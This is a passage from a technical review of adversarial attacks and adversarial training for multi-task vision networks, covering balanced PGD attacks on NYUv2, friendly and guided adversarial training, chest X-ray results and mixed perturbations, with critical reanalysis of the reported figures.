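Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\beta$ is its direction, with an entry of −1, 0 or 1 for each colour value. For a small step, the increase in each loss is approximately $\eta\,\beta \cdot \nabla_x L_i$, so the best direction is

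$$\beta^{*} = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\nabla_x L_i(x, y_i)}{L_i(x, y_i)}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues present this as an integer program that they relax and round. The answer is still exact for the linear problem, because each colour value contributes separately to the total and its best entry is the sign of its coefficient. The only approximation is treating the losses as linear.

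Balancing gives a task less weight as its loss rises, which can reverse the direction of a step. In the earlier example, the segmentation gradient at one colour value was +0.6 and the depth gradient was −0.2, so an attack on the plain sum raised the value. If the segmentation loss is 1.5 and the depth loss is 0.2, the balanced sum is 0.6/1.5 − 0.2/0.2 = −0.6, and the attack lowers the value. The balanced PGD attack recalculates the losses at every step. If the depth loss later grows to 1.0 and nothing else changes, the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, and the attack raises the value again.

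Since $\nabla L_i / L_i$ is the gradient of $\log L_i$, the balanced attack raises the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Multiplying one loss by a constant, for example by measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres, therefore does not change the attack. If the attack used the plain sum of the losses, the same change would make the depth gradient 100 times as large.

On the undefended network, the balanced attack caused an average relative performance loss of 88.51%, compared with 58.79% for the plain sum. A cruder method, which adds only the signs of the three gradients, reached 83.56%.

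### Friendly adversarial training without its early stop

Zhang and colleagues describe their defence as a multi-task version of friendly adversarial training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) designed this method to reduce the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They argue that the strongest attacks can push an image so far across the decision boundary that its features mix with those of clean images from another class. The network then has to fit both, which makes training harder and lowers clean accuracy.

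Friendly training therefore uses a milder attack. Among the perturbed images that the network gets wrong, it looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big) - \min_{y'} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y'\big) \ge \rho$$

The constraint requires some wrong label to have a loss at least $\rho$ lower than the correct label's. In practice, developers run PGD for at most $K$ steps and stop it $\tau$ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. For example, with $K = 10$ and $\tau = 1$, PGD stops after the fifth step if the fourth causes a misclassification. If no step does, PGD runs for all ten, as in ordinary adversarial training.

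These are some of the results of Zhang, Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They took the figures for ordinary adversarial training from earlier work that used the same tests:

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 8/255 | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% |
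| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 65.94% | 49.86% |

At the same budget, friendly training raised clean accuracy by two points with almost no change in robustness to PGD. In experiments with smaller networks, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy levelled off once $\tau$ reached about 2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend values of $\tau$ from 0 to 3.

The multi-task experiment set both $K$ and $\tau$ to 20. PGD could therefore never stop early, because stopping required 20 further steps after the first mistake and PGD had only 20 in total. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that friendly training with $\tau = K$ is the same as ordinary adversarial training, so the NYUv2 results don't test friendly training. A real early stop might have reduced the loss of clean accuracy, but it would require a new definition of a mistake, since a depth map is never simply right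 or wrong and a segmentation usually has some wrong pixels even before an attack.

### Training against one task protects the others

The table gives the average relative loss of performance over the three tasks. Each row is a network and each column is an attack:

| Training attack | Segmentation | Normals | Depth | Plain sum | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.65% | 53.36% | 105.74% | 58.79% | 88.51% |
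| Segmentation | 14.67% | 6.60% | 16.70% | 19.41% | 19.92% |
| Normals | 20.20% | 10.61% | 25.52% | 25.78% | 29.26% |
| Depth | 16.60% | 8.41% | 14.12% | 18.48% | 20.31% |
| Plain sum | 13.21% | 6.26% | 13.16% | 16.03% | 16.62% |
| Balanced | 13.58% | 5.97% | 12.76% | 15.98% | 16.64% |

The defence reduced the losses from between 46.65% and 105.74% to between 5.97% and 29.26%. Even the least effective choice of training attack more than halved the loss under every attack.

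Training against attacks on one task also protected the network from attacks on the others. An attack on depth caused an average loss of 105.74% in the undefended network, 16.70% in the network trained against attacks on segmentation, and 14.12% in the one trained against attacks on depth. Attacks on different tasks probably exploit many of the same weaknesses in the NYUv2 network's shared backbone. In the earlier two-task example, the tasks used different features, so training against attacks on depth left segmentation completely vulnerable.

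Normals were the least useful single target for adversarial training. The normals-trained network had the largest loss of the five defended networks under every attack, including the attack on normals, possibly because attacks on normals left many of the fragile features used for segmentation intact, so the network continued to rely on them. The clean results give this explanation mixed support. The normals-trained network kept more clean segmentation accuracy than the segmentation-trained one, but the depth-trained network kept even more and was better protected.

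Training on the balanced attack was no better than training on the plain sum. Under the balanced attack, the balanced-trained network lost 16.64% and the sum-trained network 16.62%. The two networks' losses differed by at most 0.4 points under any of the five attacks. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so differences this small mean little.

Balancing also made little difference to the attacks once the network was defended. The balanced attack did 51% more damage than the plain-sum attack against the undefended network, but only 4% more against the sum-trained network. Perhaps segmentation gradients no longer dominated the sum after adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the balanced attack beat the alternatives by up to 18.65% on defended networks, but that figure is its lead, in percentage points, over the weakest alternative on the normals-trained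 network. Its lead over the second-strongest attack was between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

### The clean cost by task

Adversarial training reduced the average clean performance by 13.75% to 16.53%, but the loss differed greatly between tasks:

| Training attack | Segmentation | Normals | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 31.54% | 4.60% | 13.46% | 16.53% |
| Normals | 25.20% | 5.58% | 12.30% | 14.36% |
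| Depth | 22.54% | 4.20% | 14.51% | 13.75% |
| Plain sum | 30.13% | 4.21% | 13.86% | 16.07% |
| Balanced | 28.67% | 3.64% | 15.64% | 15.98% |

Segmentation and normals each lost the most accuracy when the training attacks targeted that task alone. Depth lost the most under balanced training and the second most when the attacks targeted depth alone. A developer can therefore shift some of the lost accuracy from one task to another by choosing a different training attack, although the differences for normals and depth are small enough to be partly due to chance.

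Each percentage in the table is also an average over several measures, which can move in different directions. These are the results for the balanced-trained network:

| Measure on clean images | Undefended | Balanced training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 25.88 | 15.67 | 39% worse |
| Segmentation, pixel accuracy | 58.05% | 47.67% | 18% worse |
| Normals, mean error | 17.54° − 0.26° = 17.28° | 17.54° | 2% worse |
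| Normals, share within 11.25° | 36.45% | 29.93% | 18% worse |
| Normals, share within 30° | 84.91% | 87.18% | 3% better |
| Depth, absolute error | 0.55 | 0.67 | 22% worse |
| Depth, share within a factor of 1.25 | 64.61% | 55.46% | 14% worse |

The 28.67% loss for segmentation is the average of a large fall in mIoU and a smaller fall in pixel accuracy. In the segmentation-trained network, mIoU fell by 44%. The gap between the two measures suggests that rare classes lost the most accuracy, as it does for the robust street-scene networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested.

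The small average loss for normals is slightly misleading because it combines two changes that partly cancel. The defended network estimated fewer surface directions very accurately, but it also made fewer large errors. Even on clean images, a robot that needs only the rough orientation of a surface might do better with the defended network, while one that needs precise angles would do noticeably worse.

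### Adding the clean cost to the damage

Each loss under attack is relative to the network's own clean performance, so it excludes the clean performance lost to adversarial training. This is clear from the sum-trained network, which lost 6.26% under an attack on normals, although its clean performance was already 16.07% below the undefended network's. If both figures were relative to the undefended network, the attack would have improved performance. In 11 of the 25 combinations of defended network and attack, the loss under attack is smaller than the loss in clean performance from adversarial training.

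Comparing a defended network under attack with the undefended network on clean images requires combining the losses from adversarial training and from the attack. The balanced-trained network keeps about 84% of the undefended network's clean performance, and under the balanced attack it keeps about 83% of that. Its combined loss is therefore about 30% (0.8402 × 0.8336 = 0.70), compared with 88.51% for the undefended network under the same attack.

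This calculation is approximate. It treats every measure as an accuracy, but several are errors, for which the two increases compound to about 35%. Multiplying averages over tasks also gives a slightly different answer from multiplying each task's results and then averaging. With those limits, the five options compare as follows:

| Training attack | Clean cost | Loss under balanced attack | Approximate combined loss |
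|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.51% | 89% |
| Segmentation | 16.53% | 19.92% | 33% |
| Normals | 14.36% | 29.26% | 39% |
| Depth | 13.75% | 20.31% | 31% |
| Plain sum | 16.07% | 16.62% | 30% |
| Balanced | 15.98% | 16.64% | 30% |

Training against the depth attack loses the least clean performance. Training against the plain sum and training against the balanced attack give nearly identical results. Both lose about two points more clean performance than depth training, but almost four points less under the balanced attack. Normals training loses slightly more clean performance than depth training and far more under the balanced attack. Segmentation training loses the most clean performance, and under the balanced attack it loses over three points more than plain-sum training.

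Averaged over tasks, the depth-trained network gained more robustness and lost less clean accuracy than the normals-trained network. The sum-trained and balanced-trained networks both beat the segmentation-trained network on the same two measures. The same is true under each of the other four attacks. However, the normals-trained network lost the least clean accuracy on depth, so a developer who cared mainly about depth accuracy on clean images might still choose it.

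The remaining choice is between training against the depth attack and training against a combined attack. The depth-trained network loses about two points less than the balanced-trained network on clean images, but about one point more under the combined attack. On these figures, the balanced-trained network has the lower expected loss only if an attacker alters more than about 63% of the images. It has a lower expected loss than an undefended network if the attacker alters more than about 21%. As in the street-scene experiment, these thresholds assume that only average performance matters.

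### Damage to the tasks the attacker did not target

Zhang and colleagues report only averages across tasks for the defended networks under attack. If an attack on depth causes an average loss of 13%, depth might have lost 39% and the other tasks nothing, or each task might have lost 13%. The results table therefore doesn't show directly how much damage still spreads from one task to another.

The averages do set a limit, however. The three losses add up to three times the average, and an attack should not improve its own target. The other two tasks can therefore have lost at most 1.5 times the average each, on average. The first column of figures below comes from the earlier estimates for the undefended network, and the second gives this limit for the sum-trained network:

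| Task attacked | Undefended: damage to the other two | Sum-trained: upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 41% | 20% |
| Normals | 54% | 9% |
| Depth | 46% | 20% |

Adversarial training therefore seems to have at least halved the damage to non-targeted tasks, relative to each network's clean performance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the undefended network was attacked with Auto-PGD and the defended networks with PGD. But on the undefended network, Auto-PGD caused 21% to 30% more average damage than PGD in the three single-task attacks, which is probably too little to explain the difference.

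The benefit for segmentation is less certain because the sum-trained network lost 30% of its segmentation performance before any attack. If an attack on depth then did most of its remaining damage to segmentation, the final segmentation output could be no better than the undefended network's. Checking this would require the scores for each task under each attack.

Guo and colleagues do give separate scores for their defended Cityscapes network. A plain attack on segmentation still clearly harmed part segmentation and disparity, so adversarial training reduced the spread of damage but did not stop it.

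### Cheaper training with one-step attacks

Training with 20-step PGD takes about 21 forward and backward passes per update. Zhang and colleagues also trained five networks with FGSM, which takes only two. Performance on clean images fell much less with FGSM training, by 3.58% to 5.54%. Segmentation performance fell by 6% to 8%, compared with 23% to 32% with PGD training.

These networks also appeared robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked them with the one-step version of the balanced attack, they had these results:

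| One-step training attack | Clean cost | Loss under one-step balanced attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.40% |
| Segmentation | 5.54% | 8.83% |
| Normals | 3.58% | 17.09% |
| Depth | 4.13% | 13.91% |
| Plain sum | 4.84% | 9.65% |
| Balanced | 5.02% | 11.91% |

The results again give no reason to prefer balanced training. The sum-trained network lost less accuracy than the balanced-trained one, both on clean images and under all five one-step attacks. Training against attacks on surface normals again gave the least protection. Training against attacks on segmentation gave the most, although it was a dominated option with PGD.

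However, the published tests of these five networks used only one-step attacks, which are too weak to establish robustness. Against the same undefended network, the balanced attack caused a loss of 39.40% with one step and 88.51% with PGD. A defended network showed a similar gap in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, where friendly training at 8/255 gave 65.52% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 46.13% under 20-step PGD.

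Training on one-step attacks can also cause gradient masking, because the network can reduce its training loss just by making a single large step miss the harmful perturbations. A test with the same one-step attack would not reveal this. The small loss of clean accuracy is not reassuring either, because in tests by Halmosi and colleagues, the street-scene networks that kept most of their clean accuracy had almost no robustness. Attacking the one-step networks with PGD would be a simple way to check for masking. Until someone reports that test, the faster one-step method is worth investigating but is not yet an established alternative to PGD training.

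The test of the PGD-trained networks was better, but still not very demanding. Zhang and colleagues attacked them with the same kind of PGD they had used in training. They did not report results for these networks under Auto-PGD, which was the stronger attack on the undefended network, or under an attack designed for segmentation. The losses of 5.97% to 29.26% are therefore lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do within the budget.

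### Recent work on driving and dense prediction

Dense-prediction networks, such as those for segmentation and depth, produce a value for every pixel. Recent studies of adversarial training for these networks and for driving systems have mostly examined different questions from those Zhang and colleagues studied.

The closest is the later version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, whose selective attack still worked on adversarially trained networks, as described earlier. This version can also adjust the negative weights of the spared tasks automatically after each step:

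$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \lambda_i\big(L_i(x+\delta,\, y_i) - L_i(x,\, y_i)\big)$$

If a spared task's loss rises above its clean value, the task's weight becomes more negative and the next step does more to protect it. Once the loss is back at or below the clean value, the attack reduces the adjustment rate $\lambda_i$ to avoid overshooting. Adjusting the weights adds almost no computation, because the attack still needs only one forward and backward pass per step.

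None of the five training attacks used by Zhang and colleagues has negative weights. Their networks may still resist a selective attack fairly well, because it can't damage its target more than the best plain attack can. However, the damage might not be visible in the other outputs.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends adversarial training to end-to-end models, which combine the components of a driving system in one network. The paper describes the work as the first step in this area. The modules have different objectives, so the developer again has to decide which losses the training attack should raise. The method injects module-level noise guided by the model's overall objective, instead of attacking each module's loss separately. It also adapts weights to account for the modules' different contributions. This resembles the balancing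 problem on NYUv2, where a fixed plain sum worked as well as weights that changed at every step. However, modules that depend on each other's outputs could behave differently from the three parallel heads used there.

*FSPGD* (2025) examines networks that only perform segmentation. Its attack changes a network's internal features instead of relying only on the final output. It is designed to make the features of the attacked image differ from those of the clean image, and to make pixels of the same class less alike. Against networks with standard adversarial training, it did more damage than the other attacks in the comparison. For two common segmentation architectures, training on images from this attack gave robustness similar to or better than training on images from other attacks.

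A feature-based attack could also be a useful test for multi-task networks, because disrupting the shared backbone's features could harm several outputs without the attacker having to choose a weight for each task.

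## Auxiliary tasks in adversarial training of classifiers

Developers can train an image classifier on a second task and discard the extra output head afterwards. The Taskonomy experiments showed that extra tasks alone do not reliably protect a network, so some researchers combine them with adversarial training. The most extensive test of this combination is Ghamizi and colleagues' 2023 work on guided adversarial training (GAT). One auxiliary task, telling animals from vehicles, made their CIFAR-10 classifier more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Most of the other gains either disappeared under stronger attacks or were not tested against them.

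### How guided adversarial training works

GAT attaches one or more extra heads to the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier. Some of the auxiliary tasks are self-supervised, so a computer can generate the labels. In the rotation task, the extra head predicts which multiple of 90 degrees the image was turned by. In the jigsaw task, it predicts how 16 pieces of the image were shuffled. Other tasks use labels from people, such as a patient's age or a second diagnosis. The animal-or-vehicle task, which Ghamizi and colleagues call "macro", needs no new labels because the answer follows from the image's class.

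For every batch, the developer rotates or shuffles the images if the task requires it, then attacks them with ten-step PGD. The network computes each task's loss on both the clean and the attacked images, and an optimiser chooses how much weight each loss gets in the update. With task 1 as the main task, the problem is

$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_1(x_i+\delta,\, y_{i,1}), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \sum_c \big( \alpha_c^{clean} L_c(x_i, y_{i,c}) + \alpha_c^{adv} L_c(x_i+\delta_i, y_{i,c}) \big) + L^{reg} \Big]$$

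The last term, $L^{reg}$, penalises certain differences between the tasks' gradients. In the GAT paper's general formula, the attack raises the joint loss of all tasks, but in the algorithm and the main experiments it targets only the main task. After training, the developer removes the extra heads, so only the main task's robustness matters.

### Pareto-optimal weights

A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network does better on one task without doing worse on another. Suppose three networks classify images and predict their rotation. Network A has a classification loss of 0.6 and a rotation loss of 0.9, B has losses of 0.8 and 0.5, and C has losses of 0.8 and 0.9. C is not Pareto-optimal, because A classifies better and predicts rotation equally well. If these are the only options, A and B are both Pareto-optimal, and the developer has to decide which task matters more to choose between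 them.

GAT looks for such a network with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of loss $t$ with respect to the shared parameters. Before each update, MGDA chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_t \alpha_t\, g_t \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_t \ge 0, \;\; \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

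For example, let the class gradient be (2, 0) and the rotation gradient (−1, 1). With equal weights, the combined gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the rotation gradient, so a small step lowers the class loss and leaves the rotation loss unchanged. MGDA sets the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a combined gradient of (0.2, 0.6). A small step then lowers both losses at the same rate.

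If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, no small change to the parameters can lower every loss at once. Such a point is Pareto-stationary, which is weaker than Pareto-optimal. However, Ghamizi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that MGDA reaches a Pareto-optimal solution under realistic assumptions.

MGDA does not guarantee a robust classifier. A GAT network with two tasks has four losses, and MGDA gives no priority to the classification loss on attacked images, which matters most for robustness. It also gives larger weights to losses with shorter gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 3, the shorter one gets a weight of 0.9 and the longer one 0.1.

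### The curvature term

For each pair of tasks, the regularisation term adds

$$(1-\cos^2\varphi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. When the gradients have equal length, this simplifies to $(1-\cos\varphi)^2$, which is 0 if they point the same way, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 at a right angle. Ghamizi and colleagues call it a curvature measure, although it contains no second derivatives. Among adversarially trained networks, it had a correlation of −0.86 with robust accuracy. Among ordinary networks, the correlation was only −0.45.

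A correlation across networks does not prove that lowering the measure makes any one network more robust, and the theorem in the same paper seems to suggest the opposite. Like the theorem of Mao and colleagues, it implies that a small joint attack does more damage when the tasks' gradients are aligned, yet the training term rewards alignment. The theorem may not matter much here, since GAT defends against attacks that target only the main task.

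### Which tasks helped on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255. The PGD column below is for ten steps, the same as in training:

| Auxiliary task | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Macro | 73.70% | 48.38% | 32.54% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 13.82% |
| Jigsaw | 43.99% | 32.95% | 29.63% |
| Edge directions | 83.39% | 44.59% | not reported |
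| Image reconstruction | 85.11% | 42.23% | not reported |
| Depth | 43.12% | 0.5% | not reported |
| Macro and rotation | not reported | 56.21% | not reported |
| Macro, rotation and jigsaw | not reported | 28.24% | not reported |

The paper's headline result, 56.21%, comes from a network with two auxiliary tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report that network's clean accuracy or its accuracy under AutoAttack. Both omissions matter because rotation as the only auxiliary task lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, and AutoAttack cut the rotation network's robust accuracy from 36.13% to 13.82%.

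The evidence is strongest for Macro, which raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points under PGD and 5.5 points under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. The clean and PGD results were nearly the same across three training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, under Auto-PGD alone, robust accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, from 40.00% to 40.90%.

The results of the stronger tests are also not fully consistent. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher, yet the jigsaw network's accuracy was 29.63% under AutoAttack and 23.00% under Auto-PGD. At least one of these figures probably comes from a different network or set of images, so the apparent gain under AutoAttack is not good evidence that the jigsaw task helped.

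Predicting edge directions and reconstructing the image both improved clean accuracy by about ten points, and improved PGD accuracy by 5.5 and 3.1 points respectively. Both tasks are worth testing with AutoAttack. On ROBIN, another image dataset, the same two tasks raised robust accuracy from 56.78% to about 95%, with clean accuracy near 99%. A jump that large suggests the attack failed, and no stronger attack was reported on this dataset.

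Rotation probably hurt clean accuracy because GAT rotates the images before they reach the class head, which then has to recognise upside-down cars. Even without adversarial training, the rotation network reached only 69.67% on clean images, compared with 93.04% for the macro network. Jigsaw's loss has a different cause, since the jigsaw network reached 88.78% with ordinary training and equal weights, but only 41.65% with MGDA weights.

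### Taking the method apart

The extra task alone did not produce the macro network's gain. With equal weights, its robust accuracy was 32.16% or 38.24%, depending on the version of adversarial training, and both figures are below the single-task network's 39.09%. The table compares MGDA with equal weights (the better of the two versions) and with three published methods for handling conflicting gradients:

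| Weighting | Macro, clean | Macro, PGD | Rotation, PGD | Jigsaw, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.49% | 38.24% | 34.43% | 40.50% |
| Gradient Vaccine | 64.11% | 35.56% | 40.17% | 36.24% |
| Impartial multi-task learning | 69.63% | 48.21% | 39.93% | 33.84% |
| Projecting conflicting gradients | 63.76% | 44.74% | 41.59% | 33.80% |
| MGDA | 73.70% | 48.38% | 36.13% | 32.95% |

MGDA ranked first for macro, fourth for rotation and last for jigsaw, so Pareto weighting is not a generally better choice. Ghamizi and colleagues also left out an obvious control, using MGDA to balance the clean and attacked losses of a single-task network. Some of the macro network's gain may come from balancing those two losses.

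Without the curvature term, the network had 83.47% clean accuracy and 44.34% robust accuracy, which were 9.0 and 5.3 points higher than the single-task network's. Adding the term raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points, so many developers would do better to leave it out.

The choice of training attack mattered even more:

| Training attack raises | Macro: clean, PGD | Rotation: clean, PGD | Jigsaw: clean, PGD |
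|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 73.70%, 48.38% | 56.51%, 36.13% | 43.99%, 32.95% |
| Both losses | 75.20%, 36.50% | 44.90%, 24.80% | 32.20%, 17.20% |
| Auxiliary loss | 83.98%, 41.98% | 86.03%, 12.22% | 79.70%, 1.64% |

Attacking both losses lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by 11 to 16 points for every auxiliary task. Attacking only the auxiliary loss gave almost no protection with jigsaw and a little with rotation. With macro, the classifier was more accurate than the single-task network on both clean and attacked images, even though the training attacks never used the ten class labels directly. A perturbation that makes a car look like an animal also makes it look less like a car, so macro and the ten-class task share many weaknesses. On NYUv2, training against attacks on any one task protected the network against attacks on the others, but those tasks all described the same scene.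 The CIFAR-10 results show that this protection can fail when the tasks have little in common.

GAT also works with data augmentation. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Adversarial training with CutMix had 87.31% clean and 38.95% robust accuracy, and adding the macro task raised these to 87.52% and 41.09%. The gain in robustness is small, but clean accuracy is 13 points higher than with plain adversarial training.

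### Gains that stronger attacks removed

Ghamizi and colleagues say GAT does especially well when training data is scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, adding rotation as an auxiliary task raised robust accuracy under PGD from 12.46% to 39.20%, and adding jigsaw raised it to 32.14%. With the same amount of data, both tasks slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, from 14.27% to 11.56% with rotation and 11.63% with jigsaw.

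Macro had a similar effect on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, raising its PGD accuracy from 42.52% to 46.60% but lowering its AutoAttack accuracy from 36.29% to 34.44%. The paper lists the same four AutoAttack scores for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, which is almost certainly a copying error.

A test with transferred attacks helps explain these reversals. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks without any defence, made adversarial images on one and tested them on another. Images made on a single-task network fooled the rotation network 84.55% of the time, while images made on the rotation network fooled the single-task network only 37.95% of the time. They conclude that the extra task leaves the same weaknesses in place but makes them harder for gradient-based attacks to find. This is gradient masking, which they had also suspected in their 2021 study of reweighted tasks.

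### How far this is from current classifiers

The GAT paper reports gains of 3 to 26 points over earlier forms of adversarial training, but it compares GAT with weak versions of those methods. It reports 60.73% clean accuracy and 42.76% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD for TRADES, while RobustBench lists the original TRADES model at 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with unlabelled images reached 21.98% robust accuracy in the GAT paper and 58.5% in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments.

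Some of the baselines may not be single-task networks. The baseline scores for TRADES and for a faster training method match, to two decimal places, the appendix scores for the same methods with the macro task added at equal weights.

Other methods have done better without an auxiliary task. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) introduced an unrelated method, also called GAT, that reached about 52% on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. It used a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 that scored 48.38% under ten steps. Under AutoAttack, *Adversarial training via multi-guidance and historical memory enhancement* (2025) reports 55.48% and the best entry on RobustBench has 73.71%, compared with 32.54% for the auxiliary-task GAT. Differences in architecture and training data explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large for the auxiliary-task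 GAT experiments to show that auxiliary tasks would improve a well-trained modern classifier.

Some later work uses guidance without a second task. *AdaGAT* (2025) trains the classifier alongside a second network that guides it, and finds that the classifier can become more robust when the guide's clean accuracy is somewhat lower. *ExGrad* (2026) is closer to GAT's optimisation problem. It proposes explicitly subtracting the clean gradient during adversarial training, and cites the work on multi-objective optimisation that GAT uses for its weights.

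### Chest X-rays

Ghamizi and colleagues also trained networks on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, to detect one disease at a time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, and each cell below gives the clean AUC and then the AUC under attack:

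| Auxiliary task | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.76%, 50.00% | 52.42%, 55.69% | 56.66%, 38.70% |
| Enlarged heart | 71.97%, 71.20% | 55.79%, 52.74% | 57.05%, 57.47% |
| Pneumothorax | 71.92%, 70.93% | 58.86%, 47.40% | 56.74%, 32.25% |
| Age | 66.89%, 46.26% | 53.41%, 59.17% | 56.58%, 49.15% |
| Gender | 83.35%, 83.00% | 56.07%, 31.46% | 57.59%, 60.08% |
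| Jigsaw | 65.92%, 63.81% | 67.77%, 70.47% | 56.47%, 46.45% |
| Rotation | 74.50%, 78.32% | 55.98%, 52.59% | 60.00%, 60.76% |

The paper's headline robustness gain, from 50% to 83%, is for atelectasis with gender as the auxiliary task. The clean AUC rose almost as much, from 58.76% to 83.35%. The single-task networks were barely better than guessing on clean images for all three diseases, so their adversarial training largely failed. In this case, the extra task seems mainly to have made the training work.

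No simple rule predicts which auxiliary task will help. Gender was the best auxiliary task for atelectasis and the worst for edema, where it lowered the AUC under attack from 55.69% to 31.46%. Jigsaw, which lowered accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, was the only task that improved the AUC under attack for all three diseases. Auxiliary tasks improved the AUC under attack in 12 of 18 cases.

The attack also looks too weak. In 7 of the 21 networks, the AUC was higher under attack than on clean images. An attack that raises every patient's loss lowers the scores of patients with the disease and raises the scores of those without it, so the AUC cannot rise. PGD must therefore have failed on some of the images for those seven networks. The AutoAttack tests covered CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, but not the X-rays, so the 83% has not been tested demandingly.

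### Mixing the perturbations

In GAT, attacking both tasks during training made the classifier less robust. Hyun and Park (2024), in *Mixed Perturbation*, tried a different way of using the auxiliary task in the attack. They compute a separate perturbation $\eta_m$ for each task and train on a random mixture:

$$\eta_{MP} = \sum_m \alpha_m \eta_m, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1, \qquad 0.5 \le \alpha_0 < 1$$

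The main task, with weight $\alpha_0$, always supplies at least half of the mixture. The mixture is meant to vary the direction of the training attacks, so that the network trains on harmful perturbations that an attack on the main task alone would miss.

The weighted mixture of the main and auxiliary perturbations stays within the budget, but it is weaker wherever the two have opposite signs. Suppose the budget is eight levels, and the main perturbation adds 8 to a colour value while the auxiliary one subtracts 8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture adds only 1.6.

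Hyun and Park tested the method on five datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The auxiliary tasks group the existing classes, for example into odd and even digits or, on CIFAR-10, into animals and vehicles. Every network in the comparison learned one or two of these tasks, so the results isolate the effect of the training attack. The table averages three combinations of tasks for each dataset. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss from PGD, and the first figure in each cell is for training against the main task only:

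| Dataset | Clean: main only, mixed | PGD: main only, mixed | CW: main only, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0%, 99.0% | 94.8%, 93.9% | 85.7%, 79.6% |
| SVHN | 90.0%, 90.0% | 53.9%, 52.4% | 54.9%, 52.8% |
| GTSRB | 89.6%, 93.2% | 59.3%, 64.5% | 56.9%, 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8%, 83.4% | 45.9%, 47.6% | 40.9%, 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.0%, 22.1% | 5.9%, 5.4% | 7.9%, 8.5% |

Only CIFAR-10 improved under both attacks, by 1.7 and 0.6 points, but its clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Traffic signs had the largest gain under PGD but lost 3.4 points under CW. The preprint does not give the perturbation budget, so its robust accuracies are hard to compare with those of other papers.

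Hyun and Park also trained networks on a plain joint attack, which raises the sum of the task losses. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.9% reached by training on attacks against the main task alone. The 12-point drop that Ghamizi and colleagues found with a joint attack on the macro task therefore does not generalize, even to almost the same pair of tasks.

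They suggest that mixing works best when images of different classes are far apart, since traffic signs had the largest average distance between classes (67.3, against 19.1 for CIFAR-10 and 10.3 for MNIST). But the traffic-sign images were also the largest, at 112 by 112 pixels. If the distances are Euclidean, they grow with the square root of the number of colour values in an image. Dividing by that root removes the pattern, giving about 0.35 for traffic signs, 0.34 for CIFAR-10 and 0.37 for MNIST.

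Mixing also takes more computation. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 5,033 seconds with the main attack, 7,818 with one auxiliary perturbation and 11,393 with two. The preprint does not compare mixing with spending the extra time on a stronger ordinary attack.

A larger main-task weight helped with one auxiliary task on MNIST and one on SVHN, but not with the others. According to the abstract of another version of *Mixed Perturbation*, an optimised form of the method was consistently the most robust, and the non-optimised form beat existing methods in several settings.

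### A radio classifier with two security tasks

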